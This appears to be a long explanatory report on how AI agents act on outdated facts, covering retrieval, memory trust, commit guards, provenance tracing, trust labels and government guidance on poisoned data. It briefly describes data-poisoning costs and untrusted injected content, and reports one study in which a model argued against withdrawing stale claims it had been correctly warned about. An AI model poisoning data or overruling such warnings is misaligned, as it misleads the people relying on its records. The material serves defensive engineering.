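Many agents find information with a search program that ranks texts by how closely their meaning matches a question, without taking their dates into account. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of two stored statements about the cyclist Peter Sagan, one naming his team as Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one naming TotalEnergies. Both match the question of which team Sagan rides for now about equally well.

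Murshed tested this on facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as people's employers and companies' owners. A typical search ranked an outdated version first for 53 per cent of 468 questions about the current fact. Putting the newer of the two best matches first raised the share of current top answers to 92.5 per cent.

That simple repair leaves the old version in the results, where it can still mislead the model that reads them. Murshed compared two methods that put the same statement first for every question. One removed the outdated versions, and the other kept them lower in the results. When the results showed no dates, the two models that read them were 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points less accurate with the old versions present. A company that tests its search only by the top result would see no difference between the two methods.

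To remove old versions, a program must recognise that two statements concern the same fact. One program did this by matching full names, and 97.2 per cent of its top results were current. When later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 16.9 per cent. The electricity company has a similar problem matching its billing records to the land register.

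Text also rarely includes an expiry date. The sentence "Deployments go through the Leeds server" reads the same after the company shuts that server down. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied what leads a model to rely on an old note. In a typical task, a calendar showed that a meeting was in Room B, while a stored note gave Room A. The models received both as fixed text, so they didn't look anything up. The researchers varied the note's label, date, source and position.

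Removing the label that marked the text as a note made models 23 to 39 percentage points more likely to follow it. Giving the text a newer date than the calendar entry added 15 to 56 points, depending on the model. A date just one day newer produced most of this effect, and an official-sounding source mattered much less.

Trusting the newer of two dates is sensible if both show when the information was observed, but if one shows when a note was copied, a seven-year-old note could look newer than yesterday's calendar entry. With the calendar removed, the models followed the old note 92 to 100 per cent of the time. It is hard to call this a reasoning mistake, because the note was then their only evidence.

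A question can contain the outdated fact, as in the *STALE* tests. If an engineer asks how long "the warehouse on plot 2207" can go without power, an agent may give an estimate for a warehouse without checking whether the building is still a warehouse. The engineer probably took the word "warehouse" from the same register that the agent would search, so the search result would appear to confirm the description.

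To notice some changes, a model also has to make a chain of inferences that nobody has asked it to make. Chao and colleagues measured how strongly two Qwen models connected different parts of their input while answering. The models linked the question to both the old remark and the new one, but showed little sign of linking the new remark to the old. These measurements can't establish a cause, but they are consistent with the models' better performance when asked directly whether the old fact still held.

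### Whether larger and newer models do better

Larger models did better on some of these tests. Qwen3-14B made far fewer errors than Qwen2.5-7B when given an obsolete fact, though it also belongs to a newer generation. Hu and Ramachandran tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest followed a plain, outdated note instead of the calendar 19 per cent of the time, and the others almost never did.

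Larger models did no better when the note had a misleading date. In the hardest version of the test, the smallest model followed the old note 63 per cent of the time and the largest followed it every time. The larger models read the dates correctly and relied on them more. All four models are small by the standards of 2026, so the result may not hold for leading models.

The memory studies used both old and recent models. Mishra and Mishra's figure of 45 per cent comes from GPT-4.1 mini. On tasks with a changed fact, the success rate with a search-based memory ranged from 30 to 95 per cent across GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A small check with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern as the main study. Nakayashiki repeated the experiment on outdated warnings with ten further models from ten organisations, which followed the withdrawn warning in 63 per cent of decisions.

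The newest models in *STALE*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026. Nobody seems to have published scores for the stronger models released since, so 55.2 per cent probably no longer reflects the best available performance. The large gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models suggests that the task is achievable.

*DyadMem*, published in October 2026, reports results for 20 models, 16 open-weight and four proprietary. When given the right memories, the models answered between 78.7 and 96.3 per cent of questions correctly. When they had to build and search the memory themselves, the average fell to 47.7 per cent for the open-weight models and 57.4 per cent for the proprietary ones. They were especially weak at deciding how to update stored memories. Even when given the correct existing memories, the open-weight models averaged 18.6 out of 100 and the proprietary ones 24.5 on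 a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken updates. Better answers from a new model may therefore depend on another program or a person keeping its memory up to date.

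## Rechecking the facts at the moment of action

The agent that paid $700 for a ticket it had seen at $500 needed one more look at the price, taken as the order went through. A *commit guard* provides that look. It is a check that software runs at the moment an action takes effect, and it blocks the action if the facts behind it have changed. (To "commit" a change is to make it permanent.)

Guards differ in which changes they block. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of promoting a data snapshot, which means making a saved copy of a dataset the one that other programs use. An agent reads that the snapshot has passed its validation tests, that nobody has promoted it yet and that company policy allows the promotion. The record is at version 17, and each edit raises that number by one. Something then changes while the agent works out its next step.

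An *any-change guard* blocks the promotion if anything in the system has changed since the agent looked. A *version guard* blocks it if the snapshot's own record has a new version number. A *condition guard* ignores version numbers and rechecks whether the snapshot is valid, undamaged, not yet promoted and allowed by policy.

| Change before the promotion | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
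|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation (version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit entry updates the record (version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere (version 17) | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe, so the condition guard gives the right result in all three cases. But someone has to write its conditions in advance, whereas the other two guards work without anyone knowing what makes a promotion safe.

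### Why a separate check leaves a gap

Rereading a record before changing it still leaves a risk of error, because another program can alter the record between the read and the write. For example, a validation program might record a failure one millisecond after the check and one millisecond before the promotion. AWS's delayed program failed in this way, though the gap between its check and its write was much longer.

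A database can close the gap with a *conditional write*, which performs the check and the change in a single operation so that no other program can edit the record in between. For example, it can mark a snapshot as promoted only if its validation still reads "passed". Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a related check for jobs that pass from one agent to another. The old agent may not detect that it has been replaced and may keep sending changes, so the receiving system rejects any with an outdated assignment number. A current number only entitles a change to the normal checks, "not a presumption of correctness".

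Shortening the gap between reading and acting also helps. Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of linked tool calls into single tools so the agent no longer stopped to reason between them, which cut the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Likewise, a separate check removes nearly all of the accidental risk if the agent writes immediately afterward, but very little if it thinks for ten seconds first.

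### What the guards stopped, and what they blocked needlessly

Zheng and colleagues built 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file and granting someone access, on the PostgreSQL database. They tested each method in 3,520 scripted trials, in which the proposed action was always correct for the data first shown. In all but 320 trials, a second program then changed the data at the worst possible moment. The change made the action unsafe in 1,600 trials and was harmless in the other 1,600.

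| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that led to a block | Tasks safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The 45.5 per cent is 1,600 divided by 3,520. Every harmful change got past the separate check, just as it did with no check at all. The figure doesn't estimate how often such accidents happen, because the researchers decided how many harmful changes there were. The condition guard's 74.4 per cent completion rate includes all 1,920 trials that had no harmful change (54.5 per cent of the total). The rest comes from 700 trials in which the second program had itself left the task properly done.

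When changes arrived at random instead, the separate check did far better. In one setting, with 16 programs making changes while the agent paused for 0.3 seconds, 66 per cent of unguarded write attempts were unsafe. With a separate check, at most 0.2 per cent of attempts were unsafe in any setting. A company that can't change its database could reasonably start with a separate check, then add conditional writes for actions it can't undo.

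When Zheng and colleagues raised the share of changes that were harmless from 10 to 70 per cent, the version guard's needless blocks rose from 4.8 to 45.5 per cent of attempts. At 70 per cent, the condition guard safely completed 77.8 per cent of attempts, the version guard 33.5 per cent and the any-change guard 3.5 per cent. Staff would soon want to switch off a guard that stops almost everything, as Meta's engineers did with their alerts.

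Blunt guards cause far fewer needless blocks when data changes slowly. If 2 per cent of buildings change their use each year and the register has few other edits, a version guard on a building's record would almost never block a disconnection needlessly during a ten-minute wait. The electricity company could use version guards for building records and write detailed conditions only for records that change often, such as the load on a power line.

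The three guards took a median of 0.10 to 0.19 milliseconds in the scripted trials, so they use almost none of the time available for a decision. Locking the record took longer, 0.52 milliseconds, but raised safe completion to 89.8 per cent because the second program had to wait for the agent to finish. That figure slightly overstates how safe the lock is. If the second program was about to record a failed validation, the lock lets the promotion go first, and the company can still end up using a snapshot that fails its tests a moment later.

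### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The condition guard's perfect record covers only the conditions its designers had listed. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that the lists left out:

| What changed after the agent looked | Condition guard | Version and any-change guards |
|---|---|---|
| The approval for a grant of access expired | Allowed | Blocked |
| Someone promoted a newer snapshot | Allowed | Blocked |
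| Another program began replacing the same password | Allowed | Blocked |
| Another job began to use a file due for deletion | Allowed | Allowed |
| The computing pool ran out of spare capacity | Allowed | Allowed |

The condition guard let the unsafe action through in all 20 trials of every hazard. The blunt guards caught three hazards that nobody had anticipated, because those changes altered the record itself. Even the any-change guard missed the other two changes, which were in separate tables that its counter didn't cover.

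Adding the missing condition was not enough to make the file deletion safe. The researchers added a test that no other job was using the file, which worked when the other job had already been recorded. When a program was still recording the job as the deletion began, the file was still deleted in all 100 trials, because the test had read an earlier state of the table. The researchers fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record before doing anything. That prevented every unsafe deletion and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

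A guard can also check the right condition against an outdated copy of the data. When the guard read permissions from a cache that refreshed only occasionally, it missed every recent withdrawal. The electricity company would make the same mistake if its guard checked last night's copy of the land register. Checking a separate permissions system before writing was no safer in the forced trials, because the check missed every withdrawal that arrived between it and the write.

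The same difficulty arises with physical equipment. A remote switch isn't part of a database operation, so there is always some delay between the approval and the power going off. The company can keep the delay short by running the guard as close to the switch as possible.

### Version numbers supplied by the model

A version guard needs the version number of the record the agent saw. The software can save that number when it gives the agent the record, or the agent can include it in its request. The second method seems harmless because the model only has to copy a number.

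In a replay of 3,456 proposals from three small models, this method let unsafe writes through on 4.9 per cent of decisions. When the software kept the version number, no unsafe writes got through. For example, suppose the model sees version 17 but writes 18. The snapshot then fails validation, which moves the record to version 18. The guard sees that the two numbers match and allows the promotion.

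The models differed widely in how reliably they copied numbers. In 43.7 per cent of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen, and 14.7 per cent of its decisions led to unsafe writes. In a separate test, Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, produced unsafe writes on 14.8 per cent of decisions in one run and 31.7 per cent in another. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always copied correctly, and their rates of unsafe writes stayed at or below 1.1 per cent. Larger models are probably more reliable still, but there is little reason to depend on a model's copying when the software already has the right number.

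The models' stated confidence could not replace a guard. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction, their confidence scored between 0.40 and 0.57 at separating safe actions from unsafe ones. The models rated 87 per cent of their proposals in the top tenth of the confidence range. This is unsurprising because they could not see the dangerous change. If a company let "confident" actions skip the guard, about as large a share of them would be unsafe as if it had chosen the actions at random.

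What the agent learns after a block also matters, since it may simply try again. The researchers blocked 1,839 unsafe actions and varied the explanation:

| What the agent received | Tried the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| "The version changed", with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
| "The version changed", with the current facts | 26.6% |
| "A condition failed", with the current facts | 5.2% |
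| The name of the failed condition and its current value | 1.6% |

The guard would block the repeated attempts too, but each one wastes time and gives an incomplete guard another chance to fail.

These results come from invented tasks and mostly from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, though two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion, gave similar results. The same team designed the guards, the tasks and the program that judged the outcomes. The ordering of the guards follows from how they work and should hold elsewhere, but the percentages depend on the chosen mix of changes.

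### Rechecking notes, reports and screens

Agents rely on much information that has no version number, unlike some database records. Coding agents, for example, keep notes such as "I checked that this calculation matches the reference", which can become false when the reference changes. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) stores each such claim with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the exact values that the agent checked. If the fingerprint no longer matches, the system rejects any answer that depends on the claim, however good the original evidence was. It returns a separate verdict, "unprovable", when something has changed and the new content is unavailable.

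They tested this on seven generated software projects, each with 96 behaviours that an agent had previously verified. An update then altered some of the underlying values without causing an error. In each project, the agent needed to withdraw 14 to 18 of its claims about these behaviours. A check that looked only for changed files would have flagged 81 to 91, much as a version guard blocks on harmless edits. The table gives the median F1 score, where 1 means the agent withdrew exactly the right claims.

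| What the agent had from earlier sessions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with fingerprints | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Written notes | 0.270 | 0.971 |
| Nothing | 0.286 | 1.000 |

The smaller model improved a lot, but the larger one showed no statistically significant gain because it could usually work out on its own what had changed. The larger model might still need the fingerprints on real projects, which may be harder to reconstruct than these generated ones.

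Hsu and colleagues also report two sessions that show why a correct warning isn't enough. In one, Haiku received the right list of stale claims but argued against withdrawing most of them, and withdrew only 22 per cent. In another, it identified all 17 stale claims but broke the program while trying to update it, taking its score from 520 of 576 tests to zero. A warning that the model can overrule doesn't guarantee that it will withdraw stale claims. And if the original fingerprint left out a value that mattered, a change to that value raises no warning.

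Agents that manage computer networks need a further check after they act. An agent may successfully change its own router while the route never reaches the other routers. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, built EvidenceNet, which accepts a job as finished only after collecting fresh readings from the right routers. Any later configuration change invalidates all earlier readings. EvidenceNet's verdict was correct for all 45 recorded jobs, 32 of which had succeeded.

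The researchers then supplied 27 sets of readings that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, belonged to another request or predated a fault. A method that judged only the content accepted all 27, while EvidenceNet's source and freshness rules rejected them all. The network was broken only in the nine cases with outdated readings. In the other 18 it was working, so the rules blocked claims that were true but unsupported. An operator would have to decide whether that caution is worth the extra readings.

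An AI reviewer added nothing to these rules. Zhang and colleagues planted four other kinds of visible defect in 24 sets of evidence, such as an outdated snapshot or a reading contradicted by a later one, and two AI reviewers approved all 24. Simple rules written for those four kinds caught every defect, but they would miss any other kind.

For an agent that works by clicking on a screen, the evidence is a picture. Li and Wang (2026), in *TWS-V*, compare the area around the intended click with the same area just before the click. If it has changed, the agent looks for its target again. They ran 180 controlled tasks with each method:

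| Method | Completed | Wrong actions | Searches for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the remembered position | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Search again at random | 95 | 40 | 110 |
| Search again if the area changed (TWS-V) | 119 | 20 | 104 |
| Always search again | 99 | 0 | 261 |

All 20 of TWS-V's wrong actions came from a single situation. A second, identical button appeared on the screen, and in half of the cases the two buttons swapped places. The screenshots were byte-for-byte identical whether or not the buttons had swapped. A checker that clicks with probability p on that screenshot clicks wrongly in a share p of the swapped cases and misses a share 1 − p of the others. These shares always add up to 1, so a checker can't reduce one without increasing the other unless it uses information from outside the screenshot. TWS-V clicked every time, and the method that always searched again gave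 up every time.

The new target needs checking too. In another experiment, Li and Wang deliberately gave the agent some wrong replacement positions. Checking each replacement before the click raised clean completions from 78 to 96 out of 96 and prevented 18 wrong actions, but required 36 per cent more searches. Such a check can be too strict. In a simulated robot task, TWS-V rejected a good new plan for picking up a banana and ran out of time, while the same plan succeeded with two less strict methods.

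### Spending a limited number of rechecks

Some facts can be rechecked in milliseconds, but others may require a telephone call, a visit or several steps of an agent's work. When checks take that long, the organisation has to choose which facts to recheck. The fastest-changing facts are not always the best place to start, because a fact that changes every hour is soon out of date again, and some fast-changing facts hardly matter to any decision.

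Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, rank rechecks by what the answer is worth. Let q be the chance that a record is false, L the loss from acting on it if it is false, and G the gain that the organisation gives up by not acting on it if it is true. The value of finding out is the smaller of two amounts:

value = min(qL, (1 − q)G).

The value of checking a record is close to zero when the record is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, because the answer would rarely change the decision. ERRAND multiplies this value by how often the agent uses the fact and how long the answer should stay useful, then compares the result with the resources the check would use.

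Suppose that cutting off a clinic by mistake does 100 times as much harm as cutting off an empty warehouse does good, so L = 100 and G = 1. The value of a check is then 0.1 when the doubt is 0.1 per cent, 0.99 at 1 per cent and 0.87 at 13 per cent. It peaks at q = 1/101, or about 1 per cent. At the rate of change assumed earlier, a building's record reaches that level of doubt in about six months, after which the company should leave the power on until somebody has checked. If the harm and the good were equal, the value would peak at 50 per cent.

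The researchers tested ERRAND in a simulated world where an agent using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B started with 26 facts, some of which later became false. Without rechecks, the agent succeeded in 85.8 per cent of steps that relied on a fact that was still true and 6.3 per cent of those that relied on an outdated one. With at most 12 rechecks per 100 steps, ERRAND raised overall success from 51.1 to 71.9 per cent. A policy with the same limit that did not rank the checks reached 61.9 per cent.

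More rechecking did not always improve results. With no limit on rechecks, ERRAND stopped rechecking on its own after using 11.0 per cent of its steps on them. The unranked policy used 70.7 per cent and still scored 4.5 percentage points lower than ERRAND with a limit. Rechecking on a fixed schedule succeeded 68.3 per cent of the time when facts changed at the expected rates, but only 46.7 per cent of the time when they didn't.

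Wu and colleagues also let the agent learn without a separate recheck, by comparing its records with whatever it passed during ordinary work. The electricity company's meter reader does the same when passing the clinic, provided the observation is entered in the register. A recheck in the simulation also revealed the true state of the world, but checking a database again may not.

### When the authoritative record is wrong

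Every guard described here compares a proposed action with a source its designers trust. For the clinic, that source is the land register. Suppose the company installs a condition guard that opens the switch only if the register still lists the building as a warehouse. At 14:10 on the day of the power cut, the guard reads the live register, finds "warehouse" and lets the company disconnect the clinic. A version guard would allow it too, because nobody has edited the entry since 2019 and its fingerprint would still match.

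A guard would have caught nothing, because the street had changed four years earlier and nothing changed between the check and the action. A guard that consulted only the US target database would likewise have approved the strike on the school in Minab, because the school's entry still described a military site.

Security technology doesn't remove this limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that a digital signature can prove who issued a reading and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the reading was true. Li and Wang likewise note that a false timestamp is still false after it has been signed.

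An organisation also cannot count on reversing the action later, since some damage, such as spoiled vaccines, is permanent. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or recovering from errors.

A guard could catch the error if one of its conditions also checked an independent source, such as the billing records. But if the billing department had copied its building types from the land register, both would list the building as a warehouse and the switch would still open.

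## Tracing where data came from and what depends on it

The electricity company can't tell whether its billing records are an independent source on the clinic or a copy of the land register unless somebody recorded where the billing department got its building types. *Provenance* is the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and what people or programs have done to it since.

Suppose that an agent now prepares the disconnection list and that a language model writes summaries of each district for it. The word "warehouse" reaches the switch in four steps:

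| Step | Content | Made from | Date made | Oldest observation behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register entry | Plot 2207 is a warehouse | The surveyor's visit | 12 March 2019 | 12 March 2019 |
| District summary | The harbour block holds six warehouses | Six register entries | 2 February 2026 | 12 March 2019 |
| Agent's memory | Cut the harbour block first | The summary | 16 February 2026 | 12 March 2019 |
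| Decision | Disconnect plot 2207 | The memory | March 2026 | 12 March 2019 |

An agent that reads only its own memory finds a note a few weeks old. The last column shows the real age of the data behind that note. A program can fill in this column if each step copies the oldest observation date among its inputs. A maximum age would stop the decision if the company applied it to that column rather than to the note's date.

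The record should also hold the method used at each step, such as the model and instructions that produced the summary, because a summary can add errors. Two more fields, for who has verified the fact since 2019 and what has replaced it, are blank for the clinic. For an agent's memories, the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends logging the query that led to each retrieval, the items retrieved, and every answer, action and later memory they influenced.

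The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a standard format for describing provenance, PROV-DM, in 2013. It uses entities, activities and agents, where an agent is anyone or anything responsible for an activity. Here the entry and the summary are entities, writing the summary is an activity, and the surveyor and the language model are agents.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) also labels each claim with its kind, the period in which it holds and who may see it. The kinds include direct observations, reports from someone else, conclusions from other records and guesses by a language model. Under the paper's rules, a guess can never become an observation, no matter how often an agent saves it and reads it back.

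### Hashes, signatures and copies that look like agreement

Looking back along the chain, the company can ask whether the entry came from the surveyor's office and whether anyone has altered it. A *hash*, a short code that a program computes from the whole content of a file, helps with the second question. Changing one letter gives a completely different code, and with a good method nobody can practically construct a second file with the same code. If the surveyor's office publishes the hash of tonight's register, the company can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two.

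Someone who can change both the register and the published hash can still make them match. The office can prevent this with a *digital signature*, which it computes from the hash using a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Only a holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so it also shows where the file came from.

A valid signature on the entry for plot 2207 wouldn't make the entry true, and it could hinder a correction. If a clerk overwrites "warehouse" with "clinic", the old signature no longer matches, and a program may reject the correct value as tampering. The office can avoid this by adding a new signed entry that points to the one it replaces.

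Provenance also shows whether two records confirm each other. He and Yu's test is to trace each record back to its original sources and count the two as independent only if they share none. If the billing department copied the register, then the register entry, the billing record and the agent's note all go back to one visit in 2019, but a company that merely counted records would find three in agreement. The test works only if the links between records are complete. If a billing clerk retyped the building types in 2020 without noting where they came from, the billing record could be traced only to the clerk and would wrongly count as independent.

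### Withdrawing what a corrected source supported

The same links also lead forward from a source to everything that people or programs concluded from it. Correcting the source doesn't automatically update those conclusions. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 histories in which an assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored conclusions based on them. The researchers corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived. The assistant answered 90.7 per cent of the affected questions correctly when the outdated conclusion stayed in memory, and 99.6 per cent when the researchers removed it.

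The remedy is old. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace it to "truth maintenance" programs of 1979, which stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when the reasons failed. PACMI applies the idea to memories written in ordinary language. Suppose the surveyor's office at last reports that plot 2207 is a clinic. PACMI would then work as follows:

1. It stores the report and picks out up to six existing memories that resemble it.
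2. A language model classifies how the report relates to each one, for example as a duplicate, an update or a contradiction, and fixed rules check the result. The 2019 entry becomes "superseded".
3. A program follows the dependency links from that entry. The district summary and the agent's note become "needs verification", and the decision that used them becomes "historical only".
4. Everything else stays "active", including the entry for the warehouse next door. Its wording is almost identical, so a system that withdrew memories by similarity might have removed it too.
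5. When a question arrives, PACMI favours active memories if it concerns the present and older ones if it concerns the past. If the question takes a superseded fact for granted, PACMI gives the answering model both the old fact and the new one.

PACMI deletes nothing, because an investigator may later need to know what the company believed when it cut the power. A rival method in the same tests, which had a language model rewrite memories in place, answered only 42 per cent of questions about the past correctly. A new label also does not undo an action. If the switch has already opened, somebody has to close it, so the links should extend to actions and the program should alert a person.

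PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions (99 per cent correct), and the best alternative made 29 (90 per cent). The whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact, a kind that most models also got wrong in the *STALE* tests. Step 5's check on the question's assumptions mattered most. Without it, PACMI made 50 errors. Without step 3, the withdrawal of dependent conclusions, it made 11, an increase that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the model was usually given five items at a time, nearly always including the correction, so it could often answer correctly without the labels. PACMI also received ready-made dependency links, which the alternatives did not.

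He and Yu's design withdraws fewer conclusions because it keeps any that at least one complete set of valid sources still supports. Suppose an agent has concluded that a building must keep its power because a nurse reported vaccines there and an inspector separately listed a clinic. If the nurse's report turns out to be forged, the inspector's listing is enough to keep the conclusion, whereas PACMI would ask for a new check. Because the set must be complete, a conclusion that depends on two facts together is withdrawn if either is no longer valid. For example, "safe to disconnect" may require that the building has no vaccines and no patients on ventilators.

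He and Yu tried their rules on 24 hand-written cases. In 19, an agent was about to state something that needed to be qualified or withheld, such as an expired permission or a claim whose source had been revoked. The rules stopped or qualified all 19 statements and let through all five legitimate ones. A simpler rule that checked only a tag naming each record's source let through 18 of the 19. The test used no language model, and the same researchers wrote the rules and the cases, so the result confirms that the program follows its rules but can't show how well a real agent would extract claims from free text.

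Withdrawing every conclusion that depends on a corrected fact wastes effort. In Chae and colleagues' simulation, only about a quarter of these conclusions were wrong after the correction. The researchers therefore asked a language model to link each conclusion only to the memories that materially supported it. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these links reached just half of the dependent conclusions. Across all chain lengths, it reached 95 to 100 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with about two-thirds for the same number of links chosen at random. The model had nearly always linked enough facts to guarantee the conclusion, so changes to the others couldn't overturn it. In live runs, selective links reduced the number of conclusions to rework by 44 to 57 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. This reduction largely disappears when each step depends on the one before, as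 in looking up a building's owner and then the owner's telephone number.

An agent in ordinary use has to work out from conversation which facts depend on which. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, simulated long chats in which an agent checks software and later publishes it. A library passes its check because it uses a model that passed, and the model passed because a valid key had signed it. Many sessions later, a notice mentions that the key has been revoked but doesn't name the library. An agent that searches its memory for the library therefore finds only "passed".

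When its memory stored facts separately, the agent published 62 per cent of the items that had such a failure further up the chain, although every record was true when written. The researchers' system, Tether, records each verdict together with what it depends on. If any of those things later fails, Tether shows the verdict as unsettled and the agent checks again. With Tether, the agent published 0.3 per cent of the bad items and made 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32 per cent more checks than Tether.

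Those results hold only when the dependency and the verdict come up in the same session. When they came up in separate sessions, Tether published between 9.4 and 22.1 per cent of the bad items. Organisations often split knowledge this way. For example, the analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab was stored in a tool with no link to the target database.

### Labels that keep unverified data away from actions

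Withdrawal starts only after somebody has found an error, but a *trust label* can block a doubtful value before then. *Trident* (2026), a design for securing agents, labels every stored value as trusted or untrusted and treats free text as untrusted unless a rule makes an exception.

Suppose an agent pays an invoice that arrived by email. The planning program receives a sealed reference in place of each untrusted value. A language model reads the invoice and extracts the amount, but the amount stays untrusted. Before the payment, a separate program checks each field against a rule. It accepts an untrusted amount up to a cap but refuses an untrusted recipient. The account balance after the payment inherits the untrusted label. Anything that earlier agent tasks wrote is also untrusted, because otherwise an agent could turn a stranger's claim into a trusted fact by saving it as a note and reading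 it back. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) likewise requires marks on sensitive data to persist across sessions.

Labels that spread with data can block a lot of legitimate work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several such systems and finds that labels which follow data through every operation are sound but often mark too much as untrusted. If one in ten stored values is untrusted and each decision uses 20 values chosen at random, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of decisions rest entirely on trusted values. An agent that referred the rest to people would send them 88 per cent of its decisions, which they might soon approve by reflex. A rule that requires only one field to be trusted, such as the recipient, would block about 10 per cent.

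He and Yu's rules, which also stop unverified material from gaining authority, let through all five legitimate statements in their test. But five is too few to show that the rules rarely block legitimate statements, because a filter that wrongly blocked 45 per cent of them would still pass five random ones in a row about one time in 20. A company could get a better estimate by replaying a few hundred past decisions with the system unable to act on the results.

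### Poisoned data and the agencies' guidance

*Poisoned data* is data that somebody has altered or planted to change how an AI system behaves. It may be in a model's training data, or in the documents and memories that an agent reads later.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued guidance on the subject, titled *AI Data Security*. It cites 2023 research on how attackers could tamper with widely used training data. An attacker could often have gained control of enough of a large public image collection to poison it effectively for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. An attacker could also have planted false material in up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's downloadable copy. These figures don't show how much bad data a model must be trained on before its behaviour changes.

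When a dataset is a list of web pages, the people who compile it don't control those pages, so the content can change after they check it. If they store a hash of each item after checking it, anyone who downloads the dataset later can discard the items that have changed.

The guidance also advises organisations to use authoritative sources, log the path data takes through a system, and keep provenance in a signed database where people can add entries but can't secretly change old ones. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision.

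The guidance treats slow change as a sign of ordinary drift and abrupt change as a sign of attack. But one of its own examples of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres, is abrupt, and an attacker could make changes slowly. A log of who changed the unit, and when, would be better evidence than the speed of the change. For data collected from the open web, the guidance suggests trusting a picture's caption only if it appears with the picture on many websites. This makes an attack harder, but it doesn't protect against an honest mistake that many sites have copied.

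The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with US, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, lists the 2025 guidance as a resource and adds advice on agents. It asks organisations to have agents weigh how far they can trust each source, and to log what information each agent retrieved. It warns against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. It also says that the people who design or run the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks, which would rule out letting one disconnect buildings. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* asks for rules on the provenance of agents' memories and how long to keep them.

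The 2026 guidance also recommends testing messages for "integrity and freshness". In computer security, "fresh" means that an attacker hasn't recorded the message and sent it again, so a message created a second ago can pass that test and still contain a fact from 2019.

### When every link is correct and the fact is out of date

Suppose the electricity company adopts all of this. The surveyor's office signs the register, the hashes match, and the entry for plot 2207 is labelled trusted because the office is the official authority on buildings. An auditor can trace the disconnection back through the agent's note and the summary to the surveyor's visit without finding a gap. The company still cuts off the clinic. Each link in the chain records something that happened, so it remained true after the building's use changed in 2022.

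If the office had issued a new entry in 2023, the agent's note would still have pointed, correctly, to the old one. A version check would detect the change, but many memory systems can't run one. *MemShift* (2026) examined three formats for moving agents' memories between programs. All three record where a memory came from, but only one can store the source document's version, in an optional field, and that format has no rule for withdrawing a memory when the version changes. Tether prompts a new check when a higher version of anything behind a verdict appears in its memory. It repeats the prompt at every later reading, even if the check succeeds, so the extra work continues.

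Nobody issued a new entry for the clinic, so the field for what replaced the 2019 entry was blank. That could mean that the building was still a warehouse or that nobody had checked. Provenance can at least tell the company when the building was last visited and which office was responsible for the visit, and somebody can then phone the building. If it is now a clinic, the company can use the links to find every summary, note and disconnection list that relied on the old entry.

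## Which checks high-stakes agents should have to pass

The electricity company can learn from provenance records that nobody has visited plot 2207 since 2019, but it could still cut the power without telephoning the building. A requirement can prevent this if the switch can't open until somebody has made the call. Requiring a call before every action would make the agent useless, so the requirements have to depend on the stakes.

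The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They suggest requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from a person as well for high-stakes ones. They don't specify the thresholds between these levels, or how old the data behind each kind of action may be.

### Grading actions by harm and reversibility

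No law or study prescribes the scheme below. It is an inference from the experiments on agents, the software outages and the Minab strike.

| Grade | What a mistake would do | Example | Required checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Little harm, and someone can undo it completely | Drafting a list for an engineer | Schema validation, provenance |
| Costly | People lose time or money before someone undoes it | Cancelling a repair visit | The same, plus a maximum data age, a commit guard and an hourly cap |
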